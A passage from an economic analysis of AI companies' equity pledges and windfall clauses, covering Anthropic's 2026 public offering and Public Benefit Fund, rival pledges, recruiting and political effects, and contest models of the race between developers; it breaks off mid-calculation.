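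The additional 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value is at the board's discretion. If an investor buys $100 of shares that rise to $150, and the board then adds 2%, the shares are worth about $147. The addition slightly reduces a large gain and doesn't affect an investor whose shares never rise that far.

The investors who would pay for these additions have almost no power to stop them. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The general vote elects the other three, and a single share held by the seven co-founders' LLC carries 50.1% of that vote. In the S-1, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes will not usually change any result.

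The opening page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also gives the company's public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors' duty to weigh that purpose could cost investors money, but the amount isn't fixed, so it is much harder to price than the shares in the fund.

Lichtenberg's figures also help break down the 20% of shares that Anthropic says will go to the public good. The founders hold about 240 million shares each, or roughly 10% of the company between them before the offering, so their promise to give away 80% accounts for about 8%. The fund accounts for another 5%. That leaves about 7% for employees' gifts and the company's matching contributions. If Anthropic matches those gifts one for one, its contributions would come to about 3.5%, bringing the total cost to other stockholders, including the fund,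 to between 8% and 9%.

### What the public offering can show

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The offering was about $81 billion, and it grew to $93.5 billion when the underwriters used their full option to buy more. Seven companies bought another $26 billion at the same price in a private sale. After fees and about $2 billion that went to existing holders who sold shares, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion, according to Zinner. The Associated Press called it the biggest initial public offering ever.

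A signatory that had disclosed its pledge could therefore raise very large amounts of capital. The public offering is better evidence than OpenAI's early funding because most of the money in the offering did not come from a business partner, while nearly all of OpenAI's early funding came from Microsoft. The private sale is weaker evidence because five of its seven buyers sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, and $12.5 billion of their money replaced financing that Google and the chip maker AMD had already agreed to provide.

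The most that the 5% gift should have cost Anthropic in the offering is fairly easy to estimate. If investors charged for it in full, the $83 price was 95% of what they would otherwise have paid:

$83 ÷ 0.95 ≈ $87.37

Anthropic sold about 1.42 billion new shares, including those in the private sale. At $87.37 a share, it could have raised the same amount by selling 71 million fewer, or about 0.4% of the company. Selling the same number at that price would have raised another $6 billion.

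The gift had a larger cost that the share price doesn't show. Anthropic could have sold the fund's 846.8 million shares to investors instead, which would have diluted the other owners no more than the gift did. At $83 each, the shares would have raised about $70 billion, almost exactly what Anthropic has to pay under its contracts in the twelve months after September 2026. Selling so many more shares might have required a lower price, but even at a 20% discount they would have raised $56 billion.

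This money probably would not have sped up Anthropic's work in the near term. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it before the offering. With the new money, it had nearly $250 billion, less whatever it had spent in the meantime. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing over a longer period. If its revenue fell short, another $70 billion could matter.

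The fund holds a fixed number of shares, so the offering diluted its stake too. If 846.8 million shares were exactly 5% of the company before the offering, they were about 4.6% afterwards. So none of the new money went to the fund, although any later 2% additions would reduce the new investors' stakes.

### Why the share price cannot isolate the pledge

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, to about $97, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. The next day they fell about 8%, to $88.91, a bigger drop than the whole cost of the 5% gift. Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune that they fell below the offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above it, at around $120, according to Fortune.

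The share price after the offering also matters less to the race than the offering price. Zinner points out that later trades are between investors and don't change how much Anthropic raised. A lasting fall would still hurt Anthropic, because it would have to offer more shares to raise money again or to pay its staff.

Nobody knows what Anthropic would have been worth without the pledge. Investors might have deducted the full 5%, ignored the pledge, or paid slightly more because they expected the gift to earn goodwill, and any of these is compatible with an $83 price and a successful sale. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in a May funding round to about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, but much besides the pledge changed in those months, and investors might have valued the company even higher without the gift.

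A better test would compare the price just before the pledge with the price just after. Anthropic had no listed shares when it announced the fund, but people were betting on its value in prediction markets. Mowshowitz reports that its value in these markets fell by about 4% after news that its revenue growth had slowed to 45% in the third quarter. If investors fully priced in a 5% gift, the drop would be slightly larger than the one after that disappointing quarter.

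The next 2% addition could provide a clearer test, because the shares will be trading when the board decides. But a 2% fall would be hard to detect in a stock that sometimes moves 8% in a day, and investors who had expected the addition would already have paid less for their shares.

### What investors and analysts discussed

Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that announcing the fund beforehand helped potential investors to "know what they're buying". The other experts they quote mostly questioned whether the public would benefit. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it too abstract to judge. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Their objections are that the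 pledge might do too little, which doesn't support the fear that investors would have to give up too much.

Financial commentators paid more attention to governance. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private markets, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the company filed. It expected the filing to move that score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range of any item on its scorecard. The main unknowns were whether the founders would have control and what would happen to the trust. PitchBook also expected investors to demand a higher return because of uncertainty about Anthropic's suppliers after 2029.

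Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock, particularly after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Both assessments predate the share pledge, so neither measures its effect, but they suggest that investors were worried about larger and less predictable costs than a gift of 5%.

One such cost is a lost takeover offer. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference a public benefit charter makes. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation. If directors turned down an offer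 40% above the market price, stockholders would forgo far more than the 5% they gave to the fund.

Anthropic may also put off profits for years. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that the company would ask its new investors for patience while it spent billions of dollars. Rijo reports that Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million operating loss in the third, largely because it spent $5 billion on short-term computing.

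Investors often buy shares on terms they dislike. Lichtenberg notes that big investors have fought for years against share structures that give founders most of the votes, but that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Investors may likewise prefer a company that makes no gift to the public, but still buy shares in one they want if the gift is small. But Anthropic was among the most sought-after companies, and a weaker developer might get a different response.

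### OpenAI's wealth fund and Musk's promise

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would own a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies. According to Pollard and Grantham-Philips, the fund would pay its returns directly to people, whether or not they had money in financial markets. OpenAI has also reportedly offered between 1% and 5% of its own equity for a fund of this kind. At its 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth $8.5 billion to $43 billion.

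The fund remains a proposal. Sam Altman has talked with lawmakers from both parties about sharing AI companies' equity, and Senator Bernie Sanders made his own proposal for a US sovereign wealth fund in June. But when Pollard and Grantham-Philips wrote in October, AI companies had not settled how their plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

If OpenAI gave the equity alone, its shareholders would bear the whole cost. One of them is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the company, so part of the gift would move from one public-interest body to another. If every large American developer had to contribute the same fraction, the fund would not make any of them less attractive to investors than its domestic rivals. An offer that depends on others joining is therefore much safer for a company worried about falling behind than a promise it makes alone.

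Musk's promise is simpler. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that he said he would give one share of SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, "to every kid in America" in 2027. That would take about 73 million shares, one for each child in the United States. Other investors would lose nothing if Musk gave away his own shares, but issuing new ones would dilute every shareholder's stake.

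A promise of one share per child also doesn't set the value of what each child receives. A company can split each of its shares into ten, so that every owner has ten times as many shares, each at a tenth of the price. If SpaceX did that before the gift, Musk could fulfill the promise at a tenth of the cost.

The promises of 2026 differ a great deal in how firm they are:

| Promise | Who would bear the cost | Status in late 2026 |
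|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first 5% | All its stockholders | Shares placed in a fund that Anthropic owns |
| Anthropic's further 2% additions | Stockholders at the time | Optional for the board |
| Anthropic founders' 80% | The founders | Personal pledges |
| OpenAI's contribution to a public wealth fund | OpenAI's shareholders, possibly along with those of other developers | Proposal |
| Musk's SpaceX shares | Musk, if he gives his own | Public promise |

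Only the first pledge has gone far enough to show much about how investors respond. Investors have little reason to pay less for a company because of a proposal that may never take effect. Even the first 5% is less secure than it would be in an independent trust, because Anthropic still owns the fund.

### Equity pledges and windfall clauses compared

At $83 a share, the fund's holding under the equity pledge was already worth about $70 billion. Anthropic would owe nothing under the 2020 Windfall Clause, because it has an operating loss and the clause's lowest rate would begin at a yearly profit of $117 billion, based on 2025 world output.

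The balance shifts as a company grows. The table below shows how much of a company's value each pledge would take if the company is worth 20 times its yearly profit and world output stays at its 2025 level. Anthropic's further additions are calculated on the assumption that the baseline is $1.5 trillion and each step is 50% above the one before.

| Value of the company | Gift of 5% | Anthropic's pledge with every addition | Windfall Clause |
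|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| $1.5 trillion | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| $4 trillion | 5% | 9% | 0.4% |
| $10 trillion | 5% | 13% | 0.8% |
| $30 trillion | 5% | 19% | 5.1% |
| $45 trillion | 5% | 21% | 10% |

The clause takes more than a simple gift of 5% only once the company is worth about $30 trillion. If Anthropic's board made every addition, the company's pledge would take more than the clause at every value shown. If each step were a fixed $750 billion, half of the assumed baseline, the pledge would reach 27% at $10 trillion. But the board's additions are optional, unlike payments under the clause.

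Investors can also price an equity pledge more easily than the clause. Someone who thinks a company is worth $100 a share can multiply by 0.95 and offer $95. To price the clause, they must estimate the chance of profits that no company has ever earned, and the estimates of equally well-informed investors can differ by a factor of ten.

Suppose two investors value a developer at $1.5 trillion. The first sees a 1% chance that it will be worth $45 trillion, which accounts for $450 billion of the valuation, or 30%. The second sees a 3% chance, which accounts for 90%. The clause would take about a tenth of the company's value in that outcome, so it costs the first investor about 3% and the second about 9%. A 5% gift costs each of them 5%, so the first should prefer the clause and the second should prefer the gift.

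This could matter for Anthropic because its filing gives investors reason to think about extreme outcomes. Ortutay quotes its aim of helping humanity into an era when AI has "tremendous and potentially decisive influence". In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Investors who find that plan convincing would mind a windfall clause more than investors in an ordinary software company would, and the success of an offering with a 5% gift doesn't show that they would accept such a clause.

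The two pledges also expose the public to different risks. If Anthropic's value fell to $500 billion, the fund's shares would still be worth about $23 billion, while the clause would pay nothing. If one company came to earn a large part of the world's income, a 5% stake would be worth an immense sum, but other shareholders would keep the remaining 95%. The clause was designed for that situation and would take a growing share of the profits.

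## What a signatory may gain in recruits, goodwill and political protection

A pledge may cost investors money, but O'Keefe and colleagues suggest it could also bring the company three benefits: recruits who will work for less, goodwill from customers, and governments that are less inclined to tax or seize its profits. Any of these, if large enough, could cancel the handicap.

### Whether recruits accept lower pay

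To support the claim about recruits, O'Keefe and colleagues cite a finding that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. The figure appears in *Is corporate social responsibility associated with lower wages?* (Nyborg and Zhang, 2011), a study of Norway. An employer-branding company had asked students and young graduates to choose up to five employers they would most like to work for, and to tick the qualities they associated with each. A firm's score was the share of people who ticked "corporate social responsibility" among those who chose it. Nyborg and Zhang matched these scores to official pay records for about 109,000 full-time employees, and compared people of similar age, education and family status.

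The 38% is the predicted gap between a firm with a score of 1 and a firm with a score of 0, and no firm scored above 0.88. It is also slightly misread. The coefficient of −0.385 applies to the logarithm of pay, so the gap is really about 32%:

1 − e^(−0.385) ≈ 0.32

This comparison doesn't control for industry, so part of the gap could reflect lower pay in health care than in oil. After Nyborg and Zhang control for industry and other qualities of the employer, the gap is about 17% for men and 6% for women. Real firms' reputation scores also differ by much less than the full distance from 0 to 1. For men, a reputation better by one standard deviation, a typical difference between firms, goes with about 3% lower pay.

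Even 3% may be too high for AI researchers. The records cover only cash wages, and the sample includes only firms that young people already wanted to work for. In a preliminary check mentioned in a footnote, Nyborg and Zhang found no clear relationship between pay and the employer's reputation among about 6,400 recent graduates in fields such as business, engineering and IT. These graduates resemble AI staff more than the average Norwegian worker does.

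*The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2026) provides better evidence, using records of the whole Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. The researchers asked 300 people to rate how environmentally sustainable 95 industries seemed. They compared workers in the same detailed occupation, using scores from military enlistment tests to control for ability. Workers in the industries rated greenest earned roughly 5% to 10% less. Within an industry, workers at the firms with the best environmental ratings earned about 4% less than their peers. Shorter hours and faster promotion did not explain the gap.

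Experiments suggest that some workers care about an employer's conduct in itself. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, a firm that advertised its work as socially oriented attracted 25% more applicants, about the same effect as raising the wage by 36%. The people it attracted were also more productive. But *ESG Is The Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity* (Colonnelli et al., 2025) found that job-seekers in Brazil disagreed more about environmental and social practices than about any other benefit besides pay. Highly educated and politically liberal people cared most, which is encouraging for an AI company recruiting from that group.

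None of these studies tested a promise to share profits. A recruit who wants to do useful work may not care much who receives the company's dividends decades later.

The savings would also have to be large to pay for an equity pledge. OpenAI expected to spend around $6 billion in one year on stock-based pay, according to People Matters. If a pledge let it pay 4% less, it would save $240 million a year. At a 10% discount rate, that saving would be worth $2.4 billion today even if it lasted forever. Giving away 5% of OpenAI at its 2026 valuation would cost about $43 billion. TechSpot reports that OpenAI expects its stock-based pay to grow by about $3 billion a year through 2030. That would bring it to roughly $21 billion, but a 4% saving on that amount, valued the same way, would still be worth only $8.4 billion.

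The savings could cover much more of the cost of a Windfall Clause. If the clause lowered OpenAI's value by half of 1%, it would cost $4.3 billion, and the $2.4 billion saving would cover more than half of that. Hiring better people could matter more than either figure, because a few exceptional researchers might speed up the company's progress by an amount worth far more than their pay. In a later review of the research, *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, Nyborg (2014) cautions that lower wages do not necessarily make responsible firms more profitable.

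### Caps on employees' shares

A pledge can also make recruiting harder, because AI companies pay their staff largely in shares. OpenAI's stock-based pay averages $1.5 million per employee, according to Fortune (2026). A 5% gift of the company's shares would cut a package of that size by $75,000 unless the company made up the difference.

OpenAI's return caps could take much more from employees. For years it paid staff in profit participation units, which Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, describe as essentially rights to the company's future profits. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that employees' profits were capped, as investors' were. An investor's cap is a multiple of the money invested. Employees receive their units without investing any money, so their cap would need another base, such as the value of the units when granted. *Info on OpenAI's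 "profit cap"* could not determine how employee equity was treated.

Suppose someone joined OpenAI in early 2023, when it was worth $29 billion, and received units worth $1 million with a hypothetical tenfold cap. Ignoring dilution, the cap would not reduce the units' value until OpenAI was worth more than $290 billion. At $500 billion, ordinary shares would be worth about $17 million and the capped units $10 million. A recruit who expected that much growth would have had good reason to prefer a rival's ordinary shares.

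In practice, employees did very well under the caps. Fortune (2024) reported that about 400 current and former employees could sell up to $1.6 billion of stock to SoftBank, an average of $4 million each. They could cash out without waiting for OpenAI to distribute profits. The units also had a tax advantage. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide, explains that gains on them are typically taxed as capital gains, while employees may owe ordinary income tax on the restricted stock units OpenAI has granted more recently.

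It is hard to tell whether the caps drove any recruits away from OpenAI. Meta hired away more than 20 of its employees in 2025, while the old structure was still in place, and OpenAI responded with retention bonuses. But TechSpot reports that Meta was offering senior researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which could have tempted people with uncapped shares too. xAI had no caps, and People Matters reports that it also struggled to hire and keep staff. OpenAI and xAI both responded by letting new employees earn their shares sooner. Quartz argues that no AI company can hold down pay while its competitors bid aggressively. If so, a pledge might help a company win over a recruit who has similar offers elsewhere, but it won't let the company pay much less.

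Some people joined OpenAI because of its public commitments. Twelve former employees wrote in a court filing supporting Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI had used its nonprofit governance as a key recruiting tool, especially with people worried about AI safety, and that some recruits had turned down Google and Anthropic (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them and betrayed the nonprofit mission*). One of the twelve, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that he had more to lose than to gain by taking part, which makes his account more credible.

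But their filing is mainly about nonprofit control, which people can value without caring about return caps. The filing also shows that a company may lose people it recruited with a pledge, and some of its reputation, if it later weakens the pledge. Markov called OpenAI's charter "a smokescreen" for attracting and keeping idealistic staff.

### Goodwill among customers

O'Keefe and colleagues cite studies in which socially responsible companies perform better financially, and suggest that giving and success reinforce each other. This correlation is weak support for a pledge because, as Krueger and colleagues note, the causation could run the other way, since profitable companies can afford to be generous.

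Some evidence suggests that consumers act on their values. Krueger and colleagues cite research by Conway and Boxell in which people spent more at companies whose stances on controversial social issues they shared, and less at companies they disagreed with. In a 2015 study mentioned by Columbia Business School, 66% of consumers said they would pay more for products from ethical companies. But what people say in surveys is a poor guide to what they will pay, and neither finding concerns AI or profit-sharing.

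A business choosing an AI supplier has less reason than a consumer to reward a pledge. If a rival's model writes better code, a software company that picks the signatory's model out of goodwill makes its own products worse. The pledge could still matter when two models are about equally good, or when the buyer is a public body that has to justify its choice to voters. A company whose value rises in line with its sales would need about 5.3% more sales, permanently, to make up for a 5% gift of shares.

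### Protection from taxes and expropriation

Political protection could be worth far more than cheaper recruits or extra sales, because governments can take a much larger share of a company than any pledge would. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that governments may be less likely to expropriate or excessively tax a company that has already promised to share its profits. People who expect to benefit from the pledge might also press their governments to leave the company alone.

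Proponents of a windfall clause think it could be especially useful abroad. A foreign government might seize a company's local business because the profits go overseas, but it has less reason to do so if its own people will share any windfall. Other countries would also object, since the seizure could cost them their share. This argument holds only if the beneficiaries are global, because a fund that pays only Americans would give other governments little reason not to seize the business.

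A pledge pays for itself through political protection if it makes a damaging levy sufficiently less likely:

reduction needed in the chance of the levy = fraction of value given up ÷ fraction the levy would take

If a pledge costs a company 5% of its value and a levy would take half, the pledge must lower the chance of the levy by 10 percentage points to break even. The table gives the reduction needed in other cases.

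| Cost of the pledge | Levy of 10% | Levy of 25% | Levy of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of value | 5 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| 5% of value | 50 points | 20 points | 10 points |

If investors see only a 4% chance that a government will take half the company, a pledge that removed the risk entirely would be worth 2% of the company's value, less than the 5% it gives away. A clause that costs 0.5% would cover its cost if it removed even a quarter of the risk.

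In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. *Who Gets the AI Money?* (Hembree, 2026) reports that the tax would create a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion, which could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. President Trump had already suggested that the public should become a partner in AI companies. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports Trump's view that Americans will like AI better if they can benefit from its success.

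Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may be offering shares as a kind of insurance. A government that owns part of the industry has a reason to protect it from regulation and Chinese competition, and perhaps to help if the companies never become profitable. Critics of public stakes fear the same incentive. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge warned that the government "would be a shareholder and a regulator at the same time".

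A small stake creates only a limited incentive, though. If a safety rule would lower a company's value by $100 billion, a public fund with 5% of the shares would lose $5 billion, so the rule would need only modest benefits to be worthwhile for the public. A fund with half the shares would lose $50 billion.

A small stake may not win over many voters either. Suppose OpenAI gave 5% of its shares to a fund that paid out 5% of its value each year. At the company's 2026 valuation, each American would receive about $6 a year. If every company covered by the Sanders bill gave 5%, the payment would be about $100. Diamandis (2026) calculates in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* that Anthropic's fund and Musk's promised SpaceX shares together amount to roughly two days of Americans' pay. If AI companies grew tenfold, the payments could become large enough to defend politically, but the pressure for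 a bigger levy would probably have grown too.

Some supporters of public ownership also want control over AI development, which a pledge of nonvoting shares or future cash doesn't provide. Sanders argued that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", and his bill would put the public's shares under an independent commission.

### Paying twice, protecting rivals and attracting attention

A pledge does not bind the legislature. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion gives away 5% of its shares, and a new law then takes half of every shareholder's stock. The company's investors are left with $475 billion, compared with $500 billion if it had pledged nothing. The law could give credit for shares already donated, but the company cannot guarantee this when it signs.

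The company could instead write the credit into the pledge, so that it owes the beneficiaries less if a government imposes a special tax. This would protect investors from paying twice. But the first 5% a government took would then come from the beneficiaries and cost shareholders nothing, which might make such a tax easier to pass.

Political protection can also benefit rivals that give nothing. Suppose two developers would each be worth $1 trillion without any threat of a levy, but investors value each at $900 billion because there is a 20% chance that a levy will halve its value. One developer then gives away 5% of its shares, which improves the whole industry's reputation enough to halve the chance of the levy.

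| Developer | Value to investors before the pledge | Value after the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory | $900 billion | $902.5 billion |
| Non-signatory | $900 billion | $950 billion |

The pledge has gained the signatory's investors more than it cost them, but their stake is now worth 5% less than that of the rival's investors. The signatory can raise money on slightly better terms than before, but its rival's terms have improved much more. If the race depends on how much each developer can spend, the signatory may be worse off even though its investors are richer.

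This problem arose in the debate over OpenAI's proposed wealth fund. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI And xAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate shares while Anthropic was not taking part. By July, Altman was suggesting that all the leading AI companies give 5%, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). If they all contributed, none would get the protection for free. Anthropic's pledge in October raised the same problem in reverse, since any political benefit to the industry would also help OpenAI.

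A signatory gains an advantage only from protection that its rivals don't share. Regulators might treat a signatory more leniently in a merger review, or a foreign government might seize a competitor's data centres but not the signatory's. A general tax on AI companies is less likely to favour signatories, because it would normally apply to every company above a certain size.

A government stake could create new political risks. Hembree points out that if Washington owned part of OpenAI or Anthropic, allies might distrust the company the way the United States distrusted Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. Lost foreign sales would offset some of the protection at home. A pledge to an independent charity avoids this problem but gives the government less reason to protect the company.

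Finally, a pledge may draw attention to the profits it is meant to protect. Although investors may read a signature as a sign that managers doubt a windfall is coming, voters could easily conclude that managers expect one, because a company has little reason to publish a plan for sharing trillions of dollars it never expects to earn. Legislators may then ask why the public should settle for 5%. Altman pitched public stakes to the Trump administration in early 2025, and OpenAI published its wealth fund proposal a year later, two months before Sanders introduced a bill that would take half. The sequence doesn't show that OpenAI prompted the bill, and Sanders had his own justification, that AI companies had built their products on humanity's collective culture. But if a pledge made a 50% levy just two percentage points more likely, it would cost investors 1% of the company's value on top of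 the gift itself.

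## Whether a smaller prize or budget makes a non-signatory win

A pledge might slow a signatory down by leaving it with less money, as the objection assumes. It might also slow down a signatory with enough money, because its leaders have less to gain from winning and don't try as hard. Economists study this loss of motivation with models of contests, in which rivals spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize.

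### Racing for a smaller prize

Suppose two equally capable developers compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and one has pledged a tenth of it. Each decides how much to spend on the race and loses that money whatever the result. In the simplest version, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the signatory spends x billion dollars and its rival spends y billion:

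signatory's chance of winning = x ÷ (x + y)

Each developer keeps spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected prize. An extra billion raises the signatory's chance by about y ÷ (x + y)², and its rival's by about x ÷ (x + y)². So the two stop when:

90 × y ÷ (x + y)² = 1

100 × x ÷ (x + y)² = 1

Both left-hand sides equal 1, so 90y = 100x, and the signatory spends 90% as much as its rival. The signatory's chance of winning is 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or 47.4%.

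The signatory spends $22.4 billion and its rival $24.9 billion, whereas each would have spent $25 billion without the pledge. The rival spends slightly less, rather than more, because it faces weaker competition. If both had pledged a tenth, each would spend $22.5 billion and have an equal chance of winning.

The handicap is larger if small differences in effort matter more. If each developer's chance of winning is proportional to its effort raised to the power 1.5, the signatory still spends 90% as much as its rival, by the same calculation. But its chance of winning is now 0.9^1.5, or 85.4%, of its rival's, so it wins 46.1% of the time.

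In the extreme case, the developer that spends more always wins. If either developer's spending were predictable, the other could beat it by spending a dollar more, so both choose their spending at random. The signatory never spends more than the $90 billion it would keep if it won, so its rival never needs to either. In equilibrium, the rival is equally likely to spend any amount up to $90 billion. The signatory stays out of the race a tenth of the time and otherwise chooses its spending the same way. It wins half of the races it enters, or 45% of all races.

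The table gives the signatory's chance of winning for pledges of other sizes.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance proportional to effort | Effort counts to the power 1.5 | Higher effort always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% | 49.6% | 49.5% |
| 5% | 48.7% | 48.1% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 47.4% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| 20% | 44.4% | 41.7% | 40.0% |

A pledge hurts a lone signatory more when it has more rivals. In the simplest contest, pledging a tenth of the prize makes the signatory's chance of losing about 1.11 times each rival's, however many rivals there are. Against one rival, the signatory loses 52.6% of the time instead of 50%. In a field of five, it loses 87% of the time instead of 80%, so its chance of winning falls by more than a third, from 20% to 13%.

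The relevant prize is the difference in value between winning and losing. Suppose the winner will be worth $1 trillion and the loser $400 billion. A windfall clause that takes $100 billion from the signatory if it wins and nothing if it loses reduces its gain from winning from $600 billion to $500 billion, or by a sixth. In the simplest model of a contest between two rivals, the signatory's chance of winning falls from 50% to 45.5%.

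A gift of shares doesn't have to weaken the incentive. If a charity owns 5% of a company, the other owners receive 95% of the prize but also pay only 95% of the cost of pursuing it, so the level of spending that is best for them stays the same. This is an advantage over a clause or a return cap, which shares only the gains.

In these models, a developer cares only about money. Managers may also race for prestige, or because they distrust their rivals. If money makes up half of what a chief executive hopes to gain, pledging a tenth of the profits reduces the prize by only a twentieth. The models also leave out the danger of racing, which gives developers a reason to slow down even without a pledge.

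*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes that danger. In its scenario, three AI labs race from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's research adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three. In the baseline, which Gan presents as illustrative, the labs put half their computing power into research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe.

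One of the paper's variations is equivalent to cutting every lab's prize by two-thirds. The labs respond by putting only about 8% of their computing into research, and the risk of catastrophe falls to 49%. Each lab still has a one-in-three chance of winning.

Gan does not model a lone lab with a smaller prize, but the paper's equations and published results allow a rough estimate. In the baseline, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe, by at least 0.083. If one lab pledges a tenth of the prize, that threshold falls to about 0.078 for that lab. It then cuts the share of its computing used for research from 50% to roughly 40% and finishes about 1.3 months after its rivals. Its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to about 31%.

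### Racing with a smaller budget

A loss of money has a smaller effect in the same model. Gan assumes that a lab needs four times as much research computing to progress twice as fast. The amount of computing also doubles every six months, so a lab that falls behind does more of its work with later, larger supplies. If T is the number of months a lab needs to finish:

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(normal computing ÷ actual computing)

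With its normal supply, a lab finishes in 18 months. With half as much throughout, it takes 22.1 months.

Gan also assumes that a head start of one year multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The table below applies both assumptions to a lab that would otherwise be level with two rivals. The last column instead assumes that each month of head start doubles the odds.

| Cut in research computing | Delay | Chance of winning | Chance in the more decisive race |
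|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5% | Less than a day | 33.3% | 32.9% |
| 5% | 9 days | 32.9% | 29.0% |
| 10% | 18 days | 32.3% | 24.9% |
| 30% | 2.1 months | 30.0% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 4.1 months | 26.9% | 2.8% |

A 10% cut in the lab's prize delays it more than twice as long as a 10% cut in its computing, because the smaller prize makes it choose a much lower research share. A typical pledge should also reduce the budget by a smaller percentage than the prize, since a company can sell more shares to make up for a lower share price. So if managers respond to money as these models assume, weaker motivation could hurt a signatory more than a shortage of funds.

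The delays depend on how progress responds to computing, which Gan assumes rather than measures. If progress were directly proportional to computing, a 10% cut would delay the lab by 24 days instead of 18. The growth in computing supply matters more. If supply were also constant, the same cut would delay the lab by two months.

Gan's model also takes the growth of computing as given. But a leading lab may attract more customers and investors and use their money to buy more chips, so a small gap could widen. On the other hand, the table assumes that a company with less money cuts research first, when it could spend less on marketing or serve fewer customers.

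The chances in the table also depend heavily on how much being first is worth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar formula, in which the smallest lead guarantees victory when there is very little uncertainty about the technology, and a lead matters less as uncertainty grows. The fear of a funding handicap is therefore most reasonable if the rivals are nearly level, everyone knows what it takes to win, and the first to finish takes almost everything.

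Developers' funding differs by far more than a modest pledge could explain. OpenAI, which capped its investors' returns, had raised nearly twice as much as Anthropic by September 2024. If their research computing had differed by the same ratio, Gan's formula would put Anthropic 3.6 months behind over an 18-month race, compared with nine days for a 5% cut. Two years later, Anthropic went public at a higher valuation than OpenAI's most recent one. Valuation doesn't measure research progress, and Anthropic had raised much more money by then, but the early funding gap clearly didn't decide the race.

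Anthropic's pledge is small next to its planned spending. At the offer price, the shares in its Public Benefit Fund were worth about $70 billion, or 8% of the $895 billion it has committed to spend on computing. If Anthropic could have sold those shares for their full value and spent all the money on research computing, then by Gan's formula, giving them away would set it back about two weeks.

A two-week delay could still decide a close race. If a low cap on returns led many investors to refuse to invest, a developer could lose 30% of its budget, and the resulting two-month delay would be hard to make up if its rivals had started level with it.

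### When racing makes AI less safe

Winning sooner can mean taking less care, and a pledge may change that choice too. Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to a race model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each developer has a fixed capability, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, where 0 guarantees disaster if it wins and 1 rules it out. Since safety takes time, the winner is the developer with the highest score:

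score = capability − safety

A disaster leaves every developer with 0. If the winner avoids one, it receives a prize worth 1, and each of the others receives 1 minus its enmity, which measures how bad it considers a rival's safe victory compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, a rival's safe victory is half as bad as a disaster, so it is worth 0.5.

When developers know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the follower to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. If its safety is s, the follower can draw level only by lowering its own safety to s − 0.2. Overtaking the leader would then give the follower an expected payoff of s − 0.2, compared with 0.5s if it lets the leader win. The follower is indifferent when:

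s − 0.2 = 0.5s

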